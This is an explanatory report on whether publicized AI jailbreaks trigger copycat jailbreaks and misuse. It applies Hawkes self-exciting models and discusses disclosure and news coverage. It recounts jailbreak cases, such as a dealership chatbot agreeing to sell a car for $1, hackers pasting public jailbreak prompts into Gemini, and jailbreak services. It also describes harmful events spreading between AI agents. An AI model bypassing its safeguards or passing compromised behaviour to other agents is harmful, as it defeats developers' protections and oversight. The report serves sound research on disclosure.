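# Do publicized AI jailbreaks trigger copycats? Self-exciting models, the evidence, and what follows for disclosure and news coverage

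## What is being asked, and why clusters of jailbreaks might form

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse some requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. People have found and shared jailbreaks, often in public, since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and journalists report on the striking ones. This report examines whether that publicity causes more jailbreaks and more misuse of AI, or the events merely happen close together.

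Statisticians can study suspected copycat effects with a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026) applies one to shootings, and *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026) uses one for cyberattacks because they may arrive in clusters. Nobody appears to have published a Hawkes model fitted to jailbreaks or AI misuse. The nearest work, *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), projects counts of AI incidents and jailbreak prompts, with a worst case of more than 2,500 incidents a month by 2030. But incidents can increase that quickly without one causing another, so for now most of the evidence on imitation has to come from other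 fields.

### The events in question

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on its website for car shoppers. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), one visitor got it to agree to sell a car for $1. The deal was not legally binding, and the jailbreak was about as harmless as a jailbreak can be. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and this one fits that description.

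A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. For the dealer's chatbot, an example would be a paragraph that could be pasted in front of any question to make it write sonnets, do algebra homework or recommend Fords. A trick that only got it to offer cars for one dollar would not be universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, gives a real case from ChatGPT's early days, when a single text unlocked answers about cyberattacks, weapons and sexual content.

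An exploit is a program or procedure that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and an exploit release makes it public. For example, a hobbyist releases an exploit by posting a small program that lets owners of a discontinued games console run homemade games. This report covers exploits because they resemble jailbreaks and because AI now helps people write them. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case its analysts had found in which criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and, Google believed, had used AI to develop it.

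A misuse incident is a recorded case of someone using an AI system to cause or attempt harm. In a very mild case, a pupil uses a chatbot to forge a note excusing him from gym class, and the school records it after a teacher notices.

People can misuse an AI model without jailbreaking it. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that government-backed hackers used Gemini mostly for research, translation and help with faulty code. Many of the people who find jailbreaks, meanwhile, are researchers testing the safeguards. A jump in the number of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of a jump in misuse, and vice versa.

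### The chain a copycat claim needs

In this report, an imitation, or "copycat", is an event that happens because someone learned of an earlier one. To claim imitation is to claim that the earlier event was publicized, that the publicity reached someone able and willing to act, and that it led them to do something they would not otherwise have done, or to do it sooner. If any of these steps is missing, there is no imitation, however closely the events cluster.

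The dealership case shows nearly the whole chain over one weekend. On a Saturday, Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was looking at cars, asked the chatbot for a piece of computer code and got it. White posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon, and they drew thousands of likes and reposts. Hours later somebody copied them to X, and strangers began trying their own tricks on the chatbot. Its maker, Fullpath, counted more than 3,000 attempts that weekend, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*. Even here, it is an inference that the posts prompted the attempts, though an easy one, because a local car dealer does not normally attract thousands of pranksters. The Autopian's writer joined in and asked another dealer's chatbot for a new Blazer at the same price, but it refused.

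Most cases are harder to interpret, partly because whether someone is able to jailbreak a model depends on the model as much as on the person. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same news story might therefore lead to a cluster of successful jailbreaks of one company's model and only refusals from another's.

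Willingness to try a jailbreak also varies. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 803 online accounts that had shared jailbreak prompts and found that 79% had done so only once, which the researchers read as a sign of amateurs. For a casual user, seeing someone else's jailbreak could plausibly be the whole reason for trying one. A state-backed hacking group already has its reasons, so publicity can probably change only its methods or timing. Google observed such groups pasting public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and adding small requests of their own. The attempts failed, and one group abandoned the session after a refusal. These groups plainly copied the prompts, but nobody can tell from the logs whether they would otherwise have attacked Gemini some other way at that time.

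If publicity only moves attempts from June to March, it creates a cluster in March and a gap in June without changing the year's total. The earlier timing can still add to the harm. If the developer fixed the flaw in April, attempts that would have failed in June could succeed in March.

### What can spread

People who talk about jailbreaks "spreading" may mean the spread of the idea that a model can be broken, a technique for breaking it, a ready-to-use prompt or program, or the motive to try. These leave different traces. CNAS includes part of this distinction in a proposed severity scale. One axis of the scale covers how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, and it places an openly published technique one step below an openly published prompt.

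A headline is enough to spread the idea that a model can be jailbroken. If that idea is what spreads, attempts should rise against many models, including ones the story never mentioned, and the inputs should have little in common. Hardly anyone outside the companies could see this happen, because the evidence is in private logs. The idea is also the hardest thing to withhold, since even a careful announcement with every detail removed reveals it. Patching a jailbreak doesn't make the idea obsolete either. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness remains, and a sufficiently adversarial input can get past safety training.

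When a jailbreak technique spreads, it turns up in new wording and on new targets. A search for matching text will miss it, so somebody has to sort the cases by method. Shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model, experts noticed that jailbreak methods long since patched elsewhere still worked on it, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*.

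Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides a more recent example, this one involving misuse. In November 2025 the company documented how a suspected state-sponsored campaign had organized AI-run cyberattacks. By September 2026 its investigators were finding the same approach in every class of attacker they examined. This looks like a published technique catching on, but it is unclear how many of the later attackers drew on the published account, because freely downloadable software now reproduces much of the same tooling and the models improved in the meantime.

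Ready-made prompts leave the clearest trace because copies have similar wording. Shen and colleagues grouped 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and each of these was shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on and vary the prompts that work, while the rest disappear. Such a cluster should shrink when the developer patches the model, unless rewording the prompt is enough to make it work again.

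Copying is harder to trace when people use ready-made programs. Google has described underground services, including Xanthorox, that claim to run their own AI models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers may not know that a jailbreak is involved, in which case they can hardly be imitating one.

People can copy a jailbreaker's motive without copying the method. Someone who sees a jailbreaker admired or paid may want the same. The evidence would then be in who acts and what they do afterwards. Those who want status post screenshots under a recognizable handle, those who want money publish a price list, and those who want to do harm leave victims. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a hacker who turned a way round Claude's restrictions into a commercial service for attacks. If competitors then started similar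 services using other methods on other models, researchers comparing their prompts would find nothing in common, though seeing someone profit might have prompted them all.

### Attempts, successes and reports

Fullpath's logs for the dealership held more than 3,000 attempts. Fullpath said it had thwarted every one, yet a handful of screenshots showed the chatbot misbehaving. In the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the page *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* lists one incident and eight reports. A statistical model could count attempts, successes, incidents or reports as its "events", and the results would be largely unrelated.

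Attempts are the series closest to what copycats do, but usually only the company running the model can count them. There can be a very large number of attempts without any succeeding. According to CNAS, by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences over about 1,700 hours. They found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one.

Whether a jailbreak succeeded depends partly on how success is defined. Fullpath stressed that its chatbot had never given away dealership data, but a prankster needs only a funny screenshot to succeed. The industry may settle on a firmer definition. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum to rate jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easily people can deploy them. Such ratings would at least let analysts count similar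 jailbreaks together.

The chance that an attempt succeeds also changes over time. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) analyzes real conversations and concludes that assistants were becoming safer, while users' jailbreaks stayed hardly more complex than ordinary chat. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method, and in April its testers needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After a change like that, there can be a burst of successful jailbreaks even if no more people are trying than before.

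Public reports are the easiest series to obtain and the most misleading. They can appear long after the events they describe. In July 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story about requests users had made the previous summer. An analyst using publication dates would place the episode a year late.

Reports also favour novelty, so imitations are less likely to be reported. Fullpath complained, in a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, that people had played the same pranks on older chatbots without making the news. Anthropic publishes the cases it considers most notable and novel, and calls them atypical. The AI Incident Database's editors list a case as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. A close copy would therefore not increase the database's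 count of incidents, although a second newspaper article about the original would increase its count of reports.

The OECD's AI incident monitor, which gathers cases automatically from the news, has a different problem: its entries include demonstrations and coverage of research. It classed a demonstration against xAI's Grok-4 model as an incident (OECD, *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods*, 2025). Two months earlier, it had created a separate entry for news coverage of jailbreak research (OECD, *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability*, 2025).

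### Other sources of clusters, and the decisions at stake

Besides imitation, three main explanations could account for clusters of jailbreaks. The first is a common cause, such as the release of a new model, which can lead many people to start work at once. The Grok-4 jailbreak came two days after launch, and several teams demonstrated jailbreaks in a single week soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared. The second is independent discovery, in which people working separately find the same weakness at about the same time. A 2025 security notice by Cullen, which credits two people with two jailbreaks that each affected several AI services, may describe such a case. The third is that reports can prompt more reports while the number of jailbreaks stays flat, because editors follow one another's stories or look harder for similar ones.

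Two practical decisions depend on which explanation is right. The first is when someone who finds a flaw should publish it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period between the two is called the embargo. If copied prompts drive the clusters, an embargo that lasts until the patch should prevent most of them. If the idea alone is enough to prompt imitation, an embargo mostly postpones them. If imitation is rare, an embargo has little benefit and reduces the pressure on the developer to act.

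There is no settled practice for disclosing jailbreaks. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks much like conventional security flaws, giving the developer advance notice, but handles most flaws in model behaviour differently. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that developers alone set the timetable for fixes.

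The other decision, made by journalists, is whether to cover a jailbreak at all, and if so, how prominently and in how much detail. The Autopian's staff faced a small version of this decision with the dealership. Their follow-up article acknowledged that a national publication risks an observer effect when it writes about something local. They found the decision easy because the story had already gone viral and Fullpath seemed to have mostly locked the chatbot down. An editor can't rely on either reason when a jailbreak still works and few people have heard of it.

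## The self-exciting model and what its numbers mean

A self-exciting model expresses the idea that jailbreaks lead to more jailbreaks as quantities researchers could estimate: how often jailbreaks would occur without imitation, how many more each one triggers, and how soon. It extends a simpler model without imitation.

### Events that have no effect on one another

The Poisson process is the standard model for events that occur at random and independently. Its simplest form has one number, the rate. Suppose new jailbreaks of a chatbot appear at a rate of 0.2 a day, or one every five days on average. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, show that such a process is memoryless. The chance of waiting more than ten days for the next jailbreak is exp(−0.2 × 10), or about 14%, whether the last ten days were quiet or a jailbreak appeared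 yesterday.

Poisson events still bunch together by chance. In this example, 18% of the gaps are shorter than a day, so about 13 of the roughly 73 jailbreaks in a year would follow the previous one within a day.

The rate of a Poisson process can also change over time, as the rate of passing cars does at rush hour. Jailbreaks might appear at 0.2 a day in ordinary weeks and 2 a day in the week after the developer releases a new version. That would produce an obvious cluster, but the process would still involve no imitation, because its rate depends on the date and not on earlier jailbreaks.

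### The Hawkes intensity

In 1971 Alan Hawkes described a process in which the rate of events depends on earlier events. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) quotes his later remark that such processes "did not seem to have generated all that much excitement". Seismologists then used the idea to model aftershocks, and financial applications may have made it popular.

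The central quantity is the intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment, given what has already happened. In a Hawkes process it is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the intensity at time t, and μ is the baseline rate, the part that does not depend on earlier events. The sum runs over all events before t, where tᵢ is the time of event i. The function φ, called the triggering kernel, describes how much an event raises the intensity and how fast the effect fades. If φ is zero everywhere, the model reduces to the Poisson process.

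The most common choice of kernel is exponential:

φ(t) = n · b · exp(−b · t)

The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. The mean delay between an event and the ones it directly triggers is 1/b. The area under the curve is always n, so changing b changes when the triggered events happen but not their average number.

In the invented example, the baseline rate stays at 0.2 jailbreaks a day, n is 0.5, and the mean delay is five days, so b is 0.2. After a long quiet period the intensity is 0.2. A jailbreak then adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which raises the intensity to 0.3. If no other jailbreak follows, the intensity falls to about 0.24 after five days and 0.21 after ten. If a second jailbreak occurs on day five, it adds another 0.1 to what is left of the first increase, and the intensity rises to about 0.34.

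The exponential kernel is popular partly because predicting future events with it requires only the current intensity, not the dates of all past events. Seismologists prefer a power-law kernel, which fades much more slowly, because aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. The social media tutorial also uses a power law for retweets. Other kernels rise before they fall, which would suit imitations that take time to prepare.

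The choice of kernel could matter a lot for jailbreaks. In Shen and colleagues' data, the larger prompt families lasted for months. If the kernel fades within weeks, the model would count the later copies as baseline events, and the estimated branching ratio would probably be too low.

### Clusters as family trees

In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes described the same process in another way, which *Scaling Hawkes Processes* (Ko, Zhang and Holbrook, 2026) calls the immigrant-offspring representation. *Hawkes Processes* (2015) explains it with the population of a country, where people arrive by immigration or by birth. Immigrants arrive at a steady rate, and everyone, immigrant or not, has a random number of children.

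An immigrant is a spontaneous jailbreak, one that no earlier jailbreak triggered. Its children are the jailbreaks it triggers directly, its grandchildren are the ones they trigger, and so on. An immigrant and all its descendants form a cluster. The number of children per jailbreak follows a Poisson distribution with an average of n. When n is 0.5, about 61% of jailbreaks have no children.

The mean size of a cluster follows from counting generations. There is one founder, with n children on average. Each of those has n children in turn, so there are n² grandchildren on average, then n³ great-grandchildren. The expected total is

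1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. For n = 0.5 the mean cluster has two events, including the founder. This is an average over many clusters with only one event and a few that are much larger.

The long-run rate comes from the same sum. Founders arrive at the baseline rate μ, and each brings a cluster of 1/(1 − n) events on average, so the long-run rate is μ/(1 − n). In the example that is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 a day. Of those 0.4 events, 0.2 are founders and the rest are triggered. In general the triggered share is

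[μ/(1 − n) − μ] / [μ/(1 − n)] = n

The branching ratio is therefore also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) likewise interprets it as the probability that self-excitation produced a given event. Over a year, the invented chatbot would have about 146 jailbreaks, 73 spontaneous and 73 triggered.

If something, perhaps more careful news coverage, halved the branching ratio to 0.25, the number of triggered jailbreaks would fall by two thirds, from 73 a year to about 24. The drop is more than half because preventing an imitation also prevents any further imitations it would have triggered.

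As n approaches 1, clusters become very large, but the share of events with no children changes relatively little. The baseline rate is 0.2 a day throughout the table.

| Branching ratio | Events with no children | Mean cluster size | Long-run events per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 | 20 |

When n equals 1, each event directly triggers one more on average. The expected cluster size is infinite, and there is no stable long-run rate. Every cluster still dies out eventually, but some grow very large first. When n is above 1, some clusters never die out. At n = 1.5, for example, about 42% die out by chance, and the rest grow without limit in the model.

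Small errors in n matter much more when n is near 1. If the true value is 0.55 and a researcher estimates 0.5, the predicted mean cluster size is 2 instead of 2.2. If the true value is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.9, the prediction is 10 instead of 20.

### What AI data would need

In the basic model, every event has the same effect. A jailbreak that twelve people saw on a forum would raise the intensity as much as one on the evening news. Statisticians can remove this assumption by giving each event a mark, which is a recorded property that affects how strongly the event excites later ones. Earthquake models use magnitude, and the expected number of aftershocks grows exponentially with it. Models of retweets use the number of followers an account has. For jailbreaks, a natural mark would be the number of people the coverage reached.

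Alarms in a psychiatric hospital offer a close parallel to news coverage. Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, modelled violent incidents at one hospital using several years of staff records. When staff needed help with a serious incident, they sounded an alarm that everyone in the building could hear, so people in other wards knew something had happened without having seen it. The researchers compared what followed in other wards after incidents with and without an alarm, and suspected that the alarm itself had a sizeable effect. A Hawkes model with the alarm as a mark also predicted incidents better than the alternatives they tried.

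But the alarm accompanied the most violent incidents, so the effect of hearing about an incident is difficult to separate from the effect of its severity. Jailbreak data would have the same problem. Journalists are more likely to cover a jailbreak that works well, and people are more likely to copy it, whether or not they read the coverage.

The strength of excitation may also change over time, for instance as developers improve their filters. *Hawkes Processes with Stochastic Excitations* (Lee, Lim and Ong, 2016) lets the effect of each event vary randomly, though neighbouring events tend to have similar effects.

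Some outside events, such as AI model releases, can trigger jailbreaks but are not triggered by them. Laub and colleagues describe a version of the Hawkes process, the dynamic contagion process, in which such events also raise the intensity for a while. Cyberattack researchers have treated the disclosure of software flaws this way. Release dates are public and exact, so they would be easy to include in a Hawkes model of jailbreaks.

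The 2026 paper *Coupled-NeuralHP* is an example that uses data on AI, though not on misuse. It models the publication of AI patents in eight areas of technology. Patents in one area can raise the publication rate in another, and a measure of the public's response to AI also affects the rates.

Statisticians call it cross-excitation when events of one kind or place raise the rate of events of another. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, for instance, divides shootings into two types by what happened to the perpetrator. Jailbreaks might be divided by platform. The model would then have a table of branching ratios, one for each pair of platforms, instead of a single ratio.

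Suppose a jailbreak posted on either of two forums triggers an average of 0.3 more on the same forum and 0.4 on the other. Each jailbreak then triggers 0.7 more in total, and the mean cluster size is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. Someone who counted only the imitation within one forum would calculate 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. Studying one platform at a time could therefore make imitation look much weaker than it is. But modeling platforms together requires a branching ratio for the effect of each platform on itself and on every other. Ten platforms would need 100 ratios, far too many to estimate from a few hundred events.

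Finally, records often give only the day or week of an event, but the continuous model assumes exact times and does not allow two events at the same moment. In the hospital, staff rounded most times to the nearest five minutes, and about 11% of the incidents shared an interval with another. Brisley and colleagues therefore used a discrete-time version, which predicts the count in each interval. For daily data, the expected count today is the baseline plus a weighted sum of the counts on earlier days, where the weights serve as the kernel.

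Wide time intervals can hide self-excitation. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) fitted Hawkes models to alerts from software that monitors networks for attacks. Excitation was strongest with intervals of one to two minutes and weakened rapidly as the intervals grew. Jailbreaks spread more slowly than network traffic, but not always by much. In weekly data, the weekend of attempts on the car dealer's chatbot would be a single large count, which wouldn't show whether earlier attempts led to later ones.

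Late reports are another difficulty. The model proposed in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a component for reconstructing incidents' original dates and uses Google search data to help separate changes in risk from changes in attention. Without such corrections, nobody could estimate a mean delay of five days from dates that are off by a month. The data are also sparse. The AI Incident Database contained only 1,200 incidents as of October 2025, most unrelated to jailbreaks.

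### Fitting the model

Researchers usually estimate the baseline rate, branching ratio and mean delay by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the values that make the observed dates most probable. For events at times t₁ to t_N in a period of length T, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

with the integral running from 0 to T. The sum is larger when the intensity was high at the moments when events occurred. The integral is the total number of events that the model predicts, and subtracting it penalizes a model whose intensity is high all the time. The best fit has a high intensity just when events happen and a low one otherwise. A computer tries different values of μ, n and b until it can't improve the total.

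Suppose three jailbreaks occur in a 30-day month, on days 10, 11 and 12. The best Poisson model has a rate of 0.1 a day and a log-likelihood of −9.9. A Hawkes model with a baseline rate of 0.05 a day, a branching ratio of 0.5 and a mean delay of one day reaches −8.6, and other values do hardly any better. Some improvement is expected, because the Hawkes model has two extra numbers to adjust. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, the log-likelihood must rise by at least one for each extra number. Here it rises by 1.3, less than the required 2. So three jailbreaks on consecutive days are not enough to prefer a model with imitation, even before considering other explanations.

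A fitted model also gives the probability that one event triggered another. Ko and colleagues give the formula, which divides the earlier event's contribution to the intensity at the time of the later event by the total intensity at that time. In the chatbot example, if a lone jailbreak has raised the intensity from 0.2 to 0.3 and another follows within minutes, the chance that the first triggered the second is 0.1/0.3, or one in three. If the second comes five days later, the chance is about 16%. So even if half of all jailbreaks are triggered, it may not be possible to tell from the model, with any confidence, which ones they are.

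The model can also be hard to fit. The likelihood can be nearly flat around its maximum, so that quite different values of the baseline rate and branching ratio fit almost equally well. It can also have several peaks, and a search that starts in the wrong place may stop at a lower one. In their tutorial, Rizoiu and colleagues recommend repeating the search from several starting points. Events from before the records begin can also trigger events that appear in them. If a dataset of jailbreaks started in 2024, imitations of jailbreaks from 2023 would look spontaneous. According to the tutorial, this error becomes negligible in a large enough dataset, but most AI misuse datasets are small.

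### When the pool of imitators runs out

A Hawkes process has no upper limit on the number of events, but only so many people are able and willing to copy a jailbreak, and some of them will lose interest after doing it once. Epidemic models include such a limit. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, people who have caught a disease cannot catch it again, so infections slow down as fewer people remain susceptible.

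Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues (2017), in *SIR-Hawkes*, connected the two kinds of model. They multiplied the Hawkes intensity by the share of the population that has not yet acted:

λ(t) = (1 − N(t)/N) × [μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)]

where N(t) is the number of events so far and N is the size of the population. They proved that, with an exponential kernel and no baseline rate, this is the same as the rate of new infections in the SIR model, averaged over the unobserved times at which people recover. The branching ratio then corresponds to the number of people whom one case infects at the start of an epidemic. If the population is infinite, the formula reduces to the ordinary Hawkes process.

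For example, with 1,000 potential imitators and a branching ratio of 1.6, the first jailbreaks would spread quickly. By the time 500 people have acted, each new jailbreak triggers only about 0.8 more, so the wave is dying down even if no one has fixed anything. A developer who released a patch that week might wrongly credit the patch with the decline.

The researchers tested their model on Twitter cascades, in which people pass on the same post. They fitted the finite-population model and the ordinary one to the first 80% of each cascade, and the finite-population model typically predicted the rest better. They also calculated the probability distribution of a cascade's final size. For a cascade of news posts, the distribution had two peaks, one for dying out almost immediately and one for reaching most of the available population. It was impossible to tell at the first post which would happen.

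The size of the population is hard to estimate early on. In 100 simulated outbreaks with a population of 100, the method found no valid estimate in 56% of cases using only the first 5% of events. Accurate estimates required data from about half of the outbreak. In the first days of a wave of jailbreaks, when a developer would most want to know how big it could get, the timing of the jailbreaks alone would probably not be enough to estimate its size.

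The assumption of a finite population suits some kinds of jailbreak spread better than others. Most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues traced had shared jailbreak prompts only once, much as a person usually retweets a post once. But the SIR model also assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population. That is reasonable for a retweet cascade lasting minutes, but less reasonable for a prompt that circulates for months while new users arrive, or for people who try again whenever an AI model changes.

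### Contagion between AI agents

Jailbreaks might also spread from one AI system to another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, considers a fleet of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The agents share the same underlying model and can affect one another.

In this model, harm spreads in two ways. One is a common jump, a shock that hits all agents at once, such as a new technique for hiding instructions in the text that agents read. The other is a Hawkes process with cross-excitation, in which a harmful event at one agent raises the rate of such events at others. One example in the paper is a successful jailbreak that passes between agents through a shared tool.

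A company cannot remove the risk of a common jump by using more agents. If agents fail independently, the average harm becomes more predictable as the fleet grows, but a shock that hits them all does as much harm per agent in a large fleet as in a small one. The Hawkes part has the same threshold as before. In a fleet of identical agents, contagion stays under control if each harmful event triggers, on average, fewer than one other across the whole fleet. If that average is 1.5, the number of harmful events grows explosively. Splitting the fleet into two isolated halves lowers the average to 0.75, because each agent can then reach only half as many others.

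Nagaraj and Lee also show how two weak channels could together sustain an outbreak. Suppose a compromised agent spreads the problem to an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and 0.4 others by persuading them with a plausible request. An outbreak through either channel alone would die out, but the combined figure is 1.2, which is above 1, so the outbreak could grow. This assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem in both ways. If it can only persuade others, the two numbers can't simply be added, and the outbreak in this example would die out.

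The model is theoretical. The authors chose all its numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to data, and they call calibration the central open problem. Their simulations match the predicted long-run rate to within about 1% in most of the range below the threshold. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence that jailbreaks spread this way between real agents. The paper also leaves out people who might read about a jailbreak and decide to try it.

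A company may have seen only one fleet-wide event, or none, which makes it hard to estimate how much of the harm comes from each part of the model. More data might not solve the problem, because Nagaraj and Lee warn that a hidden common shock and contagion can look the same in the totals even with many events. Separating them would require something that changed contagion alone, such as a rule, adopted for reasons unrelated to any attack, that stopped some agents from contacting others.

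## Why clustering alone does not show imitation

Nagaraj and Lee warn that a hidden common shock to AI agents can look the same as contagion. The same is true for people. A Hawkes model with a constant baseline can attribute a cluster only to chance or triggering. If the baseline actually changes, the estimated branching ratio will usually be too high, and it can be far above zero even when nobody imitated anyone.

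### A release schedule that looks like imitation

In the earlier Poisson example, jailbreak reports arrive at 2 a day in the week after a model release and at 0.2 a day otherwise, without any imitation. Suppose the developer releases a new model every four weeks.

A release week brings 14 reports on average and an ordinary week brings 1.4, so the mean weekly count is (14 + 3 × 1.4)/4 = 4.55. The variance has two parts. Poisson counts scatter around their average with a variance equal to that average, which contributes 4.55. The difference between release weeks and ordinary weeks contributes

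[(14 − 4.55)² + 3 × (1.4 − 4.55)²]/4 ≈ 29.8

for a total of about 34.3. At a constant rate the variance would be only 4.55.

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, give a quick way to turn these two figures into a branching ratio. In windows much longer than the kernel, the counts of a Hawkes process satisfy

variance/mean = 1/(1 − n)², so n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

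The true branching ratio here is zero, so not covering jailbreaks would prevent none of them. But the estimate is 1 − √(4.55/34.3), or about 0.64. An analyst who trusted it would conclude that earlier reports triggered 64% of all reports, and might tell newspapers that they could prevent most jailbreaks by not covering them.

The estimate depends heavily on the window. In this table, the windows are lined up with the release dates.

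| Window | Mean count | Variance | Estimated branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.65 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| 1 week | 4.55 | 34.3 | 0.64 |
| 2 weeks | 9.1 | 48.8 | 0.57 |
| 4 weeks | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0 |

When Hardiman and Bouchaud simulated a real Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.75, the estimate approached 0.75 as the window grew, until there were too few windows to measure the variance well. In the release example, the estimate rises and then drops to zero, because every four-week window contains exactly one release week. Developers' actual releases are less regular, so the four-week counts would vary too, and the false estimate would probably never drop to zero.

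Maximum likelihood has the same weakness. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), Filimonov and Sornette tested it on artificial data resembling price changes in a stock index future. They gave each trading day its own constant rate, taken from real trading, and generated independent events at that rate. The fitted branching ratio was close to 1 over most of a 14-year period, although the true value was zero. In another simulation, they joined two Hawkes series with the same branching ratio, 0.5, but baseline rates that differed by 40%. The fitted branching ratio for the combined series was 0.9.

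Filimonov and Sornette were responding to a claim by Hardiman, Bouchaud and a colleague that the market has a branching ratio of about 1. Filimonov and Sornette's estimates for recent years were 0.7 to 0.8. In their 2014 paper, Hardiman and Bouchaud kept to a value of 1, but cautioned that it holds only if a Hawkes process represents markets exactly. They also noted that, with very wide windows, they were treating slow variation in the event rate as self-excitation. Both groups had far more events than anyone has for jailbreaks, and they still disagreed about how much of the clustering was due to triggering.

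### Clusters from records and coincidence

Reports can cluster even when people find jailbreaks at a constant rate. If an archive lists every jailbreak twice, the variance of the weekly count is twice the mean, and the shortcut gives a branching ratio of 0.29. Duplicates are easy to remove when both entries link to the same post, but harder to spot when one journalist describes a jailbreak by its effect and another refers to it by its inventor's name.

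Prolific authors cause a bigger error. Suppose authors act independently, and nine in ten post a single jailbreak while the rest each post ten variants in an afternoon. The variance is then 5.7 times the mean, which gives an estimated branching ratio of 0.58. An early success may well have encouraged an author to write the other variants, but no author learned from another. Counting only one event per author and method would fix this.

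When editors follow one another's stories, one article does trigger others. A Hawkes model fitted to articles should include this self-excitation, but the branching ratio it estimates would be for articles, not jailbreaks.

Rounded dates can create false bursts of events. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at a rate of seven a second and grouped those that fell in the same second. They then scattered each group at random within a much shorter interval, as an analyst might if they believed the timestamps were accurate to a millisecond. The fitted branching ratio was 0.856, though no event had triggered another. An archive could cause the same error by entering the first of the month for incidents whose exact day is unknown. Spreading the events over the whole interval of uncertainty avoids false bursts, but it also erases any real ones shorter than the interval. Researchers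 studying mass killings have also disagreed over binned data.

Missing events usually lower the estimate. If the true branching ratio is 0.5 and an archive misses half of all events at random, the shortcut gives about 0.37. But events may not be missing at random. If the archive's volunteers are busy for a few months and then return, the record will have a gap followed by an apparent burst.

Independent discovery is harder to distinguish from imitation, because the events are real, close together and alike. A new model may share a weakness with older ones, so everyone who tries a familiar method in launch week finds that it works. Private reports to the developer can help separate the two. If three people reported the flaw before anyone published it, they did not get the idea from published accounts of it, though they might have talked to one another.

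### Why a flexible baseline does not settle the matter

Letting the baseline vary can correct this only if it varies on the right timescale. In financial data, *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that an overly smooth baseline led to overestimates of the branching ratio, and that the baseline had to follow changes over a few tens of minutes. In the release example, every four-week period has the same average rate, so a baseline that could change only from month to month would stay flat and the false estimate would remain.

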